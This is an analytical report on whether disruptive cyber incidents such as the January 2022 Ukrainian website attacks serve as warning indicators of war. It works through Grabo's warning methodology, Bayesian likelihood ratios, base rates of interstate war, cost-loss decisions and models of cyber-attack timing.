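# Disruptive Cyber Incidents as Warning Indicators of Coming Military Action

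## What warning indicators and disruptive cyber incidents are

A disruptive cyber incident is a hostile act through computer networks that stops, damages or defaces a system, rather than only stealing from it or watching it. Governments and analysts sometimes read such an incident as a sign that a state will soon begin, or sharply widen, its use of armed force against another state. The best-known example is Ukraine in January 2022. Attackers disrupted about seventy Ukrainian websites overnight while Russian troops were massing near the border. Within a day, *Be Afraid*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, asked whether Russia's attack had begun. Russia invaded just under six weeks later. One such case can't show how many wars began without a disruptive cyber incident, or how many incidents were not followed by military action.

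The term "warning indicator" comes from indications and warning, the intelligence work of watching a list of signs and telling decision-makers when those signs suggest an attack is coming. An indicator is an observable event that analysts expect to be more common before an attack than at other times.

### How analysts watch for war

Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, wrote one of the best-known accounts of warning intelligence. *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972) was secret when it first appeared, and her *Warning Intelligence* (1987) is a short introduction for the public. She traces the specialty to the Cold War scares of the late 1940s, especially the Berlin blockade, when small groups of officials began to list activities that might precede hostilities. Such a list is called an indicator list, and a listed activity that actually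 occurs is called an indication. Grabo thought "indication" was well chosen because an indication is only a symptom of what may happen.

*Study in Indications Methodology*, an article that the CIA has since put online, describes a Cold War list of 123 types of action that a country in the Soviet or Chinese camp might take if it intended to wage war. One was active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or surface vessels. It became an indication when a Soviet Tu-95 bomber flew over the US aircraft carrier Constellation, but no war followed. A single indication rarely means much, and the method depends on many appearing together.

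To draw up a list of warning indicators, analysts work backwards from the attack. An army that is about to invade has to mobilise, move its units to forward positions, build up supplies and find transport, so each of these steps goes on the list. The list also includes things a state might do but doesn't have to, such as stepping up hostile propaganda. Someone then has to watch for these indicators. After North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 caught US agencies largely by surprise, they set up an interagency Watch Committee, which met at least weekly and lasted for 25 years. The agencies also built up alert centres with officers on duty around the clock.

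According to Grabo, intelligence services nearly always warn through a series of reports rather than a single alarm, and the reports may or may not grow firmer as indications come in. In her view, the most accurate warnings tend to come from analysts who have tracked small signs for weeks or months, rather than from those who read the newest reports fastest. A warning is useless until it reaches and convinces a decision-maker. The National Intelligence University (2024) likewise describes warning as explicit communication that prompts a response.

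Warnings differ in how much time they leave. Tactical warning, as Grabo describes it, means that the attack is under way, or so close that the forces are in motion or beyond recall. Commanders can react to it, but political leaders have practically no time to make decisions. Strategic warning comes early enough for countermeasures, and ideally early enough to prevent the war. *Operationalizing Cyberspace as a Military Domain* (Ablon, Binnendijk et al., 2019) quotes NATO's glossary, which instead uses "tactical" for notice of a local attack and "strategic" for notice that hostilities in general may be imminent. Grabo's distinction is more useful for judging an indicator because it depends on whether anyone could still act in the lead time, the interval between the indicator's appearance and the military action.

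Analysts also distinguish an adversary's capability from its intent. Military facts go a long way towards establishing capability. Intent depends on a political decision that a few people may make in private, and Grabo says bluntly that the political evidence for it is usually poor. Political signs can't be counted as tanks can, seldom change a state's ability to attack, and are easy to fake. A government that wants surprise can also avoid giving nearly all of them, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor. Yet Grabo considers intent the central question and holds that analysts can judge it only in its political context. Her partial solution is to treat military preparations in a crisis as evidence of intent too, because states do not normally undertake sudden, massive and disruptive preparations at a time of high tension with no thought of using force.

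A cyber incident is a hostile act, but by most of Grabo's criteria it resembles a political sign more than a military one. An invading army can do without it, it costs little compared with a mobilisation, and outsiders can imitate it. So even before looking at any cases, there is reason to expect it to be weaker evidence than a troop build-up. An attack on the victim's military communications is a partial exception, because it directly helps the soldiers who follow.

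### Kinds of cyber incident, and when the victim notices

| Kind | What the attacker does | Disruptive? | When the victim sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Floods a website or service with traffic so that users cannot reach it | Yes | Almost at once |
| Defacement | Replaces the content of a website, often with a threat | Yes | When someone opens the page |
| Wiper | Destroys the data on infected computers | Yes | When the data disappear, though the break-in may be much older |
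| Industrial sabotage | Stops or damages equipment such as an electrical substation | Yes | When the equipment fails, though the break-in may be months older |
| Espionage | Copies information or watches its owner | No | Late, or never |
| Pre-positioning | Gains hidden access so as to disrupt the system later | Not until the attacker uses it | Late, or never |

Most of these have occurred in the war in Ukraine. GLOBSEC (2023), a think tank in Bratislava, lists denial-of-service attacks, wipers and information stealers since the 2022 invasion, along with fake ransomware, which looks like a demand for money but only makes the machine unusable. It also describes Industroyer 2, malicious software for attacking the power grid, which the security company ESET and Ukraine's computer emergency team stopped in time to protect a high-voltage substation. Because a stopped attack disrupts nothing, anyone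 counting disruptive incidents has to decide whether to include attempts.

In sabotage, a long time can pass between the break-in and its effect. *Cyber threats before the start of war*, an article on the trade site B2B Cyber Security, dates the first intrusions behind Ukraine's December 2015 power cut to more than six months before the outage. This is a weak source, but if the dating is right, a defender who had spotted the break-in would have had half a year's notice of the power cut.

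Hidden access to a network is, in Grabo's terms, evidence of capability, because a state that gains it may hold it for years without using it. It may still be worth watching for, since an attacker must obtain it before an attack and defenders sometimes find it. The National Security Archive (2022) records a campaign that reached American power and water utility networks, which the security company FireEye traced to Sandworm, a hacking group with ties to Russian military intelligence. The Cipher Brief's *The Ukraine Cyber Crisis* included the view that repeated attempts to get into sensitive American and European infrastructure were meant as preparation for a crisis like the one in 2022.

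Espionage is an even weaker warning sign. Hultquist (2022), in *Anticipating Cyber Threats as the Ukraine Crisis Escalates*, called it a regular facet of global activity, so its presence alone cannot show that a war is weeks away. An unusual surge might, and in 2014 FireEye made roughly that claim about malware traffic. But the surge would have to stand out from a lot of noise. NATO alone detects about 550 million suspicious events a day, according to the head of cybersecurity at its communications agency, cited by Ablon and colleagues.

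Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an incident and for whom, can take months after the incident is detected. On 24 February 2022, hackers attacked Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. The European Union, Britain and the United States formally blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days later.

The technique doesn't reveal the purpose either. In May 2021, criminals hit Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, with ransomware. The software never directly touched the industrial controls, but the operator shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and panic buying caused shortages. In *Using Intent-Based Indications and Warning to Prevent Terrorist Cyber Attacks*, Kolva, Ante and Folk (2023) argue that a terrorist group trying to spread fear might have done the same thing with the same keystrokes, or only a few different ones. The same is true of a state.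 The Colonial Pipeline attack was a disruptive incident under any reasonable definition, but it had nothing to do with war.

### Warning of a cyber attack, and warning of war

Most of what people have written about "cyber indications and warning" concerns a different task from forecasting war. The aim is to foresee the cyber attack itself. Moore, Limbago and colleagues (2018), in *A Framework for Cyber Indications and Warning*, proposed a seven-step method for this on behalf of the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a US association that links intelligence agencies with private companies. Ablon and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, adapted it to NATO's needs in six steps:

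1. Rank the systems that the alliance cannot do without.
2. Keep a current list of the groups most likely to attack them.
3. Write scenarios of how those groups might go about it.
4. Break each scenario down into observable indicators.
5. Find at least one regularly updated source of data for each indicator.
6. Fix the procedures for passing on a warning, and rehearse them.

The indicators in the fourth step range from technical traces, such as the email address behind a malicious web domain, to money flowing into a hacking unit. Talk of sanctions can be a political indicator, since North Korean cyber operations increased after news of a proposal for stricter UN sanctions. In *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents*, Lilly, Ablon and colleagues (2019) tested a method of this type on a campaign of deceptive emails that the Russian group APT29 sent to US agencies, think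 tanks and businesses in November 2018.

Ablon and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can watch only for scenarios they have thought of, and that the methods of 2019 mostly produced indicators of attacks that had already happened.

This work uses political tension to forecast cyber attacks. Treating a cyber attack as a sign of war requires the opposite inference, from the attack to military action. Skill at forecasting attacks does not carry over to forecasting war, because even a defender who could foresee every wiper attack would still need to find out whether such attacks tend to come before invasions.

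### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim allows no exceptions. Shortly before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, writing in Good Authority, quoted some commentators who warned that all military action in Eastern Europe "will be preceded by a cyber pulse". The Lonergans were sceptical, and thought the hacking of Ukrainian networks might be preparation for war, a coincidence, or an alternative to fighting.

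A single miss, meaning military action with no disruptive cyber incident before it, refutes the rule that every war follows such an incident. False alarms, where an incident occurs but no military action follows within a stated period, do not contradict the rule, because it can hold even if some incidents lead to no war. They do determine whether the rule is useful to someone who has just seen an incident. The rule also needs a time limit and a minimum incident size before anyone can test it. Hackers cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 and again in 2016. If an incident may come years before the war, or may be as small as one defaced website, practically any invasion of Ukraine would confirm the rule.

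In the weak form, an incident raises the odds of war when other signs are already present. Tatyana Bolton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, took roughly this position in C4ISRNET's *Experts urge caution in assessing Ukraine cyberattacks*. With Russian troops gathering, she thought the January 2022 attacks "may very well signal" the start of a Russian assault, but noted that nothing yet tied them directly to Russia.

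No single case can refute a claim about odds, but it would count against this one if such incidents were as common in crises that pass as in crises that end in war. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if an attack is coming divided by its probability if one is not, would then be one, and a forecaster should stay at the base rate, the frequency of war in comparable cases. The relation could even be negative. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) recalls that some pundits before the invasion expected cyber conflict to replace physical conflict. If they were right in general, a cyber attack in a crisis would make war less likely. Satellite photographs had shown the Russian build-up for months by January 2022, so testing the weak form also means asking how much the hacking added for someone who had already seen them.

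Either form can be true but of no practical help if the lead time is too short. The attack on the KA-SAT network came one hour before the invasion, according to CASSIS's *Russia's cyber fog in the Ukraine war*. It fits the "cyber pulse" rule, but by Grabo's test it was tactical warning at best, and only for someone who understood within that hour what had happened and who was behind it.

Long lead times cause another problem because attackers change their dates. Hitler repeatedly postponed his offensive in the West during the first months of the Second World War, often at the last minute. Grabo points out that many of the warnings that looked false that winter were correct when issued. They still made people skeptical, and when Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, neither the French nor the Dutch had put their forces on alert. A test that allows only two weeks between sign and attack would count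 those warnings as false alarms, while a test that allows two years would count almost nothing as a false alarm.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences. The Lonergans feared that missing real signs would let Vladimir Putin get his way in Ukraine, and that reading intent into ambiguous ones could needlessly escalate a crisis with a nuclear power. How strong a sign has to be therefore depends on what a government would do in response. Grabo thought that an estimate in early December 1941 of even a 10% chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led the US Navy to disperse its fleet.

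## How much a cyber incident should change a forecast of war

How much a cyber incident should change a forecast of war depends on how likely war was beforehand and how much more often such incidents happen before wars than at other times. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the two.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Written with odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

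new odds of war = old odds of war × likelihood ratio

The proof takes three steps. There are two ways to work out the chance that a period contains an incident and also ends in war, and they must agree:

P(incident) × P(war given incident) = P(war) × P(incident given war)

The same holds for periods that do not end in war:

P(incident) × P(no war given incident) = P(no war) × P(incident given no war)

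Dividing the upper equation by the lower one cancels P(incident) and leaves the new odds equal to the old odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose, for illustration, that a disruptive cyber incident occurs in 90% of the 90-day periods that end in war between two states and in 30% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is then 3. If the chance of war was 1% before the incident, the incident raises the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, a chance of about 3%. The chance stays low because periods that don't end in war are far more common. Out of 1,000 periods, 10 end in war and nine of those contain an incident, but so do 297 of the other 990. Only nine of the 306 periods with an incident end in war.

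Suppose troops have massed on the border and the forecaster already puts the chance of war at 30%. (Forecasters published figures of this kind before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.) The same incident triples the odds, from 3:7 to 9:7, which raises the chance of war to about 56%. This forecast is higher than before because the troops had already raised it, not because the incident is stronger evidence.

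The absence of an incident is also evidence. In this example, 10% of run-ups to war and 70% of quiet periods pass without one, a ratio of one seventh, so a 30% chance of war falls to about 6%. The drop is this large because the example assumes that nearly every attacker hacks first. If only half of run-ups contain an incident, its presence raises the 30% chance to about 42%, and its absence lowers it to about 23%. A forecaster who believed the strict "cyber pulse" rule, that every war follows a cyber attack, would have to cut the chance of war to zero whenever no attack appeared, and would therefore wrongly rule out any war that began without hacking.

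### How often wars begin

The historical rate of wars between states can help check whether 1% and 30% are sensible starting points. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed the Correlates of War dataset, a standard list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. It includes 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with a new one every 1.91 years on average. Clauset found that their timing is statistically indistinguishable from a process with a constant yearly chance of a new war. At that rate, there is about a 12% chance that a war between states starts somewhere in the world in any given 90 days.

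The chance is far smaller for any one pair of states. Today's 195 or so states form about 19,000 pairs, so one new war every 1.91 years gives each pair an average annual chance of roughly 1 in 36,000. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, calls this kind of base rate almost useless because most pairs of countries, such as Indonesia and Bolivia, have no dispute to fight over. Rao argues that almost any warning looks hysterical when compared with such a rate.

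Rivals are a better comparison. Gale's *Handbook of International Rivalries* attributes nearly 80% of the warfare of the past two centuries to roughly 200 strategic rivalries, meaning pairs of states that see each other as threatening enemies. If these pairs produced four fifths of the new wars in Clauset's count, and all 200 rivalries had existed at once, each would have had roughly a 0.2% chance of producing a war in a given year. The real figure must be higher because rivalries begin and end. With fifty active at a time, it would be about 0.8% a year, or 0.2% per 90 days. A 1% chance per 90 days therefore suits rivals in a tense period better than in an ordinary one.

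Lesser confrontations are more common. *Artificial Intelligence for Conflict Management* (2007) uses data from 1946 to 1992 on pairs of states that are neighbours or include a major power. New militarised disputes began in 892 of 27,737 pair-years, or 3.2% a year. That is about 0.8% per 90 days, close to the 1% in the example, but a militarised dispute can be just a threat or a show of force. Such disputes also tend to recur. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) draws on 2,369 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which two states with a previous conflict between them began another.

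Once a crisis has begun, the base rate is much higher. The International Crisis Behavior project lists 512 crises from 1918 to 2021, about five a year. A case qualifies when leaders perceive a serious threat, have little time to respond and face a real possibility of military hostilities. In the project's data since 1945, Rao reports, 17% of crises reached full-scale war and about another quarter reached serious clashes. The opening move made a large difference:

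- Crises that began with violence escalated to serious clashes or war about 61% of the time.
- Crises that began with a nonviolent military move, such as a mobilisation, did so about 19% of the time.
- Crises that began with verbal, political or economic acts did so about 23% of the time.

By that record, 30% is somewhat high for a crisis that opens with troop movements, though build-ups as large as Russia's in 2021 and 2022 are unusual. Starting from 19%, the incident in the example would raise the chance to 41% instead of 56%. The comparison is rough because crises have no 90-day limit and the 19% includes serious clashes short of war.

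The base rate also depends on what counts as a war and what counts as a new one. *UCDP* (2026), a summary from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, reports eight active conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. The programme counts conflicts with about 25 battle deaths in a year, rather than requiring 1,000. Not all eight were new, since they include the war between Russia and Ukraine. But Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts four in 2024, so at least four of the eight had been inactive the year before. Rustad notes that several were dormant border conflicts that turned violent.

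Whether those four are "new" depends on how an onset is defined. The *UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook* (Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz, 2024) offers a choice of gaps, from one year to twenty, after which renewed fighting counts as a fresh onset. Thailand and Cambodia, on the 2025 list in OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026), had last fought in 2011, so their 2025 fighting is an onset under a ten-year gap but not under a twenty-year one. *Global trends in armed conflict*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists only six conflicts between states for 2025. A forecaster in 2026 has good reason to start above Clauset's long-run average, but how far above depends on the definition used.

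Cyber incidents are far more frequent than wars on any of these counts. *Visualizing Hybrid Threat Dynamics* (Clipea, 2026) uses a European dataset with 2,250 politically motivated incidents from January 2020 to April 2025, about 35 a month. At that rate, about 800 would occur in the average interval between new wars in Clauset's data. Many of the incidents were thefts that disrupted nothing, and analysts would not treat every one as a warning of war.

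How much an incident should change the forecast depends on what counts as an incident. If any hack counts, a heavily targeted country such as the United States will suffer one in almost every 90-day period, whether or not a war is coming. The two probabilities in the likelihood ratio are then both close to 100%, so the ratio is close to one and an incident should barely change the forecast. A useful indicator has to be an event that rarely happens to the threatened country in quiet times.

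### Indicators that share a cause

A forecaster can correctly multiply the likelihood ratios of several indicators only if the indicators are independent given whether war is coming. For example, among periods that end in war, a cyber incident must be equally likely with or without a military build-up, and the same must hold among periods that stay quiet.

Political tension makes this unlikely. A government in a bitter dispute may move troops and also allow its hackers to attack, without having decided on war. Suppose that incidents occur in 30% of quiet periods overall, but in 75% of the quiet periods in which troops have massed. If they still occur in 90% of run-ups to war, the ratio after a build-up is 90 to 75, or 1.2. The incident then raises the chance of war from 30% to 34%, rather than to 56%, because it is mostly evidence of bad relations, which the forecaster could already infer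 from the build-up.

The dependence can also work in the other direction. If states that are only bluffing mass troops but hold back their hackers, so that just 10% of the build-ups that don't lead to war include an incident, the ratio rises to 9 and the chance of war to 79%. A forecaster therefore needs to know how often incidents occurred in crises that passed without war, rather than how often they occur in ordinary peacetime.

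Research on crises suggests that such dependence is common. *Strategic Rivalries, Protracted Conflict, and Crisis Escalation* reports that rivalry makes escalation to war more likely and interacts with other predictors, including the balance of capabilities and the issues in dispute. A perceived threat to a state's existence may be another shared cause. In Rao's figures, crises in which leaders saw such a threat escalated to serious clashes or war about 69% of the time, against about 37% for crises with lower stakes. Leaders who fear for their state's survival have more reason to mobilise, and probably more reason to hack.

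The error grows quickly when a forecaster counts one event as several. One group hit the Ukrainian websites in January 2022 in a single operation, so the attacks are one piece of evidence. Treating just three of the websites as separate indicators, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 27 and raise a 30% chance to 92%.

The starting figure can also cause double counting. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, Rao explains, a contract priced at 30 cents means that bettors put the chance of the event at 30%. If the price dates from after the news of an incident, bettors have already taken the incident into account, so a forecaster who multiplies the odds by 3 because of it counts it twice.

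### The choice of time window

The likelihood ratio also depends on how long before a war an incident can occur and still count. Suppose incidents happen at a steady rate in quiet times and at a higher steady rate in the 90 days before a war, with both rates set to match the example. Suppose too that the chance of war is 1% for a 90-day window and rises as the window lengthens.

| Window | Run-ups with an incident | Quiet periods with an incident | Likelihood ratio | Chance of war before | Chance after an incident |
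|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 54% | 11% | 4.8 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 90 days | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| One year | 97% | 76% | 1.3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |

With a one-year window, 97% of wars follow an incident, but 76% of quiet years also contain one, so the indicator is nearly useless. The 30-day window gives the strongest evidence but misses almost half of the wars. Forecasters have to choose the window before looking at the cases, because choosing it afterward would let them make the record look good either way.

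The chance of war falls from 30% to 6% only after all 90 days have passed without an incident, and by then the war is either starting or not. After 30 days without an incident, on the same assumptions, the chance is still about 18%. If attackers save their hacking for the last hours before a war, as happened with the KA-SAT satellite network in 2022, weeks without an incident should not reassure anyone.

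### When a warning justifies acting

Whether a government should act on a warning depends on costs as well as the probability of attack. Suppose a government can disperse its aircraft for 20 million dollars, and an attack would cost it 100 million dollars more if the aircraft stayed where they were. Dispersal costs 20 million whether or not an attack comes, while waiting costs, on average, 100 million times the probability of attack. The two are equal when that probability is 20%. Under the general form of this comparison, called the cost-loss rule, a government should act when the probability of attack exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert.

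At a forecast of 30%, this government should disperse its aircraft before any incident occurs, so an incident that raises the forecast to 56% does not change the decision. If dispersal cost 50 million dollars, the threshold would be 50%, and the incident would justify dispersal. At 70 million dollars, even 56% would be too low. News of a cyber incident has practical value only when the threshold lies between the forecasts with and without it.

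Weak evidence can justify cheap precautions. Suppose that keeping offline copies of government records costs $2 million and would avert a loss of $100 million in a war. The copies are worth making if the chance of war is above 2%, so an incident that raises it from 1% to 3% justifies them, although war remains very unlikely. By the same reasoning, Grabo's 10% figure for Pearl Harbor makes sense if dispersing the fleet would have cost less than a tenth of the loss it would have averted.

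A shorter lead time raises the threshold by reducing the loss that can be averted. If the warning comes so late that dispersal would save only 30 million dollars' worth of aircraft, the threshold rises from 20% to 67%, and a 56% chance no longer justifies the expense. The rule also assumes that acting leaves the probability of war unchanged, but military precautions often change it. An adversary may mistake them for preparations to attack, or may abandon its own plan because it has lost surprise. Governments therefore have to add the risk of provocation to the cost and the chance of deterrence to the benefit, though both are hard to express in dollars.

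### What repeated false alarms do to decision-makers

Under the cost-loss rule, governments should accept many false alarms. With a threshold of 2%, acting is worthwhile even if 49 out of 50 alarms are false. In the example with a 1% starting chance, there are 33 false alarms for every correct one. After repeated false alarms, officials may stop responding, as the French and Dutch did before May 1940. This is known as the cry-wolf effect.

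Part of this is ordinary learning. An official with no record to go on might start by giving each alarm an even chance of being right. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from a run of failures, the chance that the next alarm is right is 1 in n + 2 after n false alarms and no correct ones. That is 20% after three false alarms and about 17% after four, so an official with a threshold of 20% would stop acting after the fourth.

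That could easily be a mistake. Suppose the alarms are right 25% of the time, which is often enough to justify acting. The chance that the first four are all false is 0.75 to the fourth power, or about 32%. So nearly a third of officials in this position would give up on a warning system that deserved their attention, even though their reasoning was sound. Later alarms could restore their trust only if one came true, which would mean a war they had not prepared for.

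A correct warning can look false if the adversary postpones its attack, or calls it off after the government responds to the warning. Officials who judge warnings only by whether war followed will therefore underrate some correct ones, including those that did the most good by helping to prevent an attack.

A stricter indicator reduces false alarms but misses more wars. Suppose analysts count only attacks on military communications, and these occur in 30% of run-ups to war and 2% of quiet periods. Among 1,000 periods, each with a 30% chance of war, false alarms fall from 210 to 14, but wars that begin without the indicator rise from 30 to 210.

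Analysts can avoid some of this trade-off by reporting a probability instead of sounding an alarm. An official who has heard "25%" four times and seen no war has little reason to think the analysts were wrong. The official can also match the response to the probability, for example by backing up data at 3% and dispersing forces at 30%. This works only if the probabilities are roughly right, and estimating them from cyber incidents requires knowing how often such incidents occurred in crises that ended peacefully.

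## Why an attacker might hack before a war, or not

Attackers' aims partly determine how often cyber incidents come before wars and how often they occur in crises that pass. An attacker might hack to support an imminent invasion, to avoid using military force, to pursue a separate aim, or to send the other side a message. Scholars have defended each of these explanations, and each gives forecasters a reason to treat an incident differently.

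### Four accounts of how hacking relates to force

If hacking complements force, attackers use it to help the first strikes succeed. Hackers might blind early-warning radar so aircraft can approach unseen, cut the links between commanders and their units, or flood mobile networks so soldiers can't use their phones. Defenders can often repair such damage, so the attacker gains most by causing it just before the fighting starts. Six weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, Healey applied this reasoning in *Preparing for Inevitable Cyber Surprise* (2022) and expected any Russian attack to open with a cyber attack. On this account, an incident should sharply raise the estimated odds of war, especially if it hits military communications, but it may give only hours of warning.

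If hacking is a substitute for force, a cyber incident should lower the odds of war, because the attacker has chosen to hack instead. The standard example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The United States and Israel allegedly used it in place of Israeli air strikes. In June 2019, after Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but let a cyber attack on Iranian computer systems go ahead.

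Hacking can't fully substitute for military force, because hackers can't occupy territory. Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* argues that cyberwar by itself can't achieve conquest or, in most cases, coercion. Nadiya Kostyuk and Gartzke's *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* suggests that Russia spent eight years trying to get its way in Ukraine partly by hacking, and invaded when that failed. If so, the hacking came before the war even though its purpose was to make a war unnecessary.

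Kostyuk and Gartzke favour a third account, in which states mostly use hacking and force independently. Hacking is good for gathering intelligence, stealing technology and swaying opinion, while a state that wants land or a change of regime still has to send soldiers across the border. These different aims lead to different timing. Their *Fighting in Cyberspace* (2024) supports this account with a statistical study of rival states. If this is right, an incident should give little warning of military action beyond what it reveals about bad relations. Healey's *Cyber Effects in Warfare* (2024) gives an example of how coincidence can mislead. In February 1998, the US Defense Department feared that a hacking campaign, later known as Solar Sunrise, was meant to disrupt a show of force against Iraq, but the two turned out to be unrelated.

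Finally, a leader may hack in order to look tough without fighting. Erica and Shawn Lonergan call this accommodative signalling in *Cyber Operations, Accommodative Signaling, and the De-Escalation of International Crises* (2022). Because a cyber attack usually kills nobody and does limited damage, it lets a government act without forcing the other side to hit back. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano similarly wrote in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) that cyber operations have tended to give great powers a way out of escalation. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis* adds that this works best alongside other signals, such as the long-range bombers that the United States flew from home to strike targets in Iraq and Syria.

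A cyber attack can also carry a more threatening message. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) describes an attack meant to test whether an opponent is serious about the issue in dispute. The victim may struggle to tell this from an attempt to calm things down. Erica Borghard (now Erica Lonergan) and Jacquelyn Schneider had earlier concluded that hotlines, diplomacy and even big weapons systems are often better for signaling than cyber operations.

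A forecaster who can't tell which account fits can learn little from an incident. Suppose incidents occur in 60% of run-ups to war and 20% of crises that end without war if hacking complements force, that these figures are reversed if hacking is a substitute or a way out, and that both are 30% if hacking is independent. With equal weight on these three possibilities, an incident has about a 37% chance of occurring whether or not war is coming, so the likelihood ratio is one and the forecast should not change. Putting half the weight on the complement account and a quarter on each of the others gives a ratio of 1.3, which raises a 30% chance of war to about 36%.

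### What it takes to prepare an attack

Even an attacker who wants to combine hacking with an invasion may not manage it. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer argues that hackers face a trade-off among speed, the intensity of effects, and control over them. They have to find a weakness in a system that someone else designed, exploit it without being noticed, and learn enough about the system to make it fail as intended. Hurrying leads to mistakes, and reaching more machines makes discovery more likely.

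Maschmeyer measured preparation times for five disruptive operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. They ranged from three months for an attack on the election commission to 31 months for the second attack on the power grid. Stuxnet took about five years. Speed made the election attack less effective, because the hackers overlooked the commission's backups and staff restored the system before polling day.

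A leader who decides on war in January can't order a blackout for February unless hackers already have access to the grid. The work behind a major attack during a crisis probably began long before, perhaps when nobody had decided on war. Denial-of-service attacks and defacements take much less preparation, so a government can order them on short notice. But they take so little effort that a government with no intention of fighting might also use them, which makes them weaker evidence of coming military action.

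Timing the attack is another problem. Once hackers use a weakness, the defender can find and fix it. If the invasion slips by three weeks, the hackers have to keep their access hidden for that long or waste it. Few armed forces are equipped for this coordination. Kerttunen (2023), in *The Absolute Ideal*, found that few countries can support combat operations with cyber tools they can deploy in the field.

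Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned the question of when to use such a tool into a mathematical model. In each period, the attacker sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use the tool or save it. The choice depends on two probabilities:

- Stealth (S) is the chance that the tool will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work if the attacker does not use it.

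The attacker picks a threshold and uses the tool whenever the stakes reach it. Let q be the chance that they do so in a given period, G the average gain when they do, and w a discount for later gains. The value of the tool, V, is then:

V = q × (G + wSV) + (1 − q) × wPV

The first part covers periods when the attacker uses the tool, and the second covers periods when it waits. Solving for V gives:

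V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

The best threshold maximizes V. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and using the tool halves its chance of surviving. If an unused tool is certain to survive, the attacker should wait for stakes of at least 4. If an unused tool has a 10% chance of surviving, the attacker should use it at once, whatever the stakes.

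An attacker gains even more by waiting when a few events matter far more than the rest. If the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 instead, the attacker should save the durable tool for the top two outcomes rather than the top three. War is rare and its stakes are enormous, so under this model attackers have a reason to keep their best tools for the war itself and stay quiet in the crisis before it.

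Defenders can change this calculation by fixing weaknesses as a crisis grows. If that lowers an unused tool's chance of surviving from 100% to 50%, the best threshold in the original example drops from 4 to 2. In response to Russian intrusions in December 2021, the United States and Britain sent teams to strengthen Ukraine's networks. The model implies that such help could prompt attackers to use tools they would otherwise have saved. A burst of attacks might then be a response to the victim's precautions rather than a sign of a decision to invade.

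The model doesn't fit a deliberate invasion perfectly, because it assumes that the attacker doesn't know when the stakes will be high. A government that sets the date of its own war does know, so it has even more reason to wait until then to hack.

Scholars disagree about how these pressures combine in an acute crisis. Healey and Jervis expect states to strike early, because leaders will see an advantage in going first and fear that their tools will stop working. They compare the danger to the mobilisation timetables of 1914. Maschmeyer (2022), replying to Healey's (2022) objection that the trilemma argument ignores several key factors, instead expects cyber operations to become less attractive as an attacker's goals become more important and urgent. Much depends on whether the attacker already has working access. A state that has it can strike within hours and may fear losing the chance,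 while a state without it has to fight by other means.

Artificial intelligence might shorten the preparation for a cyber operation. In *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow*, Neslony (2026) draws on two decades in American cyber operations to argue that the delays come mostly from how US Cyber Command organises its force. He writes that only dozens of its roughly 6,200 people can build and adapt tools during an operation. He proposes putting their skills into AI agents, which would handle reconnaissance, check access and choose tools for less experienced staff. He wants cyber teams to be able to act within 30 minutes.

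Neslony argues from experience rather than measurements, and he accepts that attacks on well-protected targets such as power grids will still take months or years. But if he is right about easier targets, attackers will more easily time their hacking to coincide with troop movements, and defenders will have less time to spot the preparations.

### Why a planner might keep quiet

A visible cyberattack weeks before an invasion gives the victim warning, which may prompt the government to fix its networks, disperse its forces and ask allies for help. The attacker can also lose a source of intelligence, since the victim may find and close the access that spies were using. A planner who wants both surprise and disruption should therefore save the disruption for the first hours of the war.

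Some planners may not want much disruption. Kostyuk and Gartzke point out that Russian forces in Ukraine used Ukraine's commercial networks to communicate, and relied on Google Maps because their paper maps were out of date. Listening to Ukrainian conversations was probably more useful to them than shutting down the network. Russia also expected a short war, and would have had to pay to rebuild whatever it broke.

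Surprise matters less to an attacker whose troops are already in plain view. In January 2022, with Russian troops already massed near Ukraine, defacing some Ukrainian websites revealed little more. Japan had far more to lose from a visible warning before Pearl Harbor. Disruptive incidents are therefore least likely to occur before attacks that other indicators also fail to reveal.

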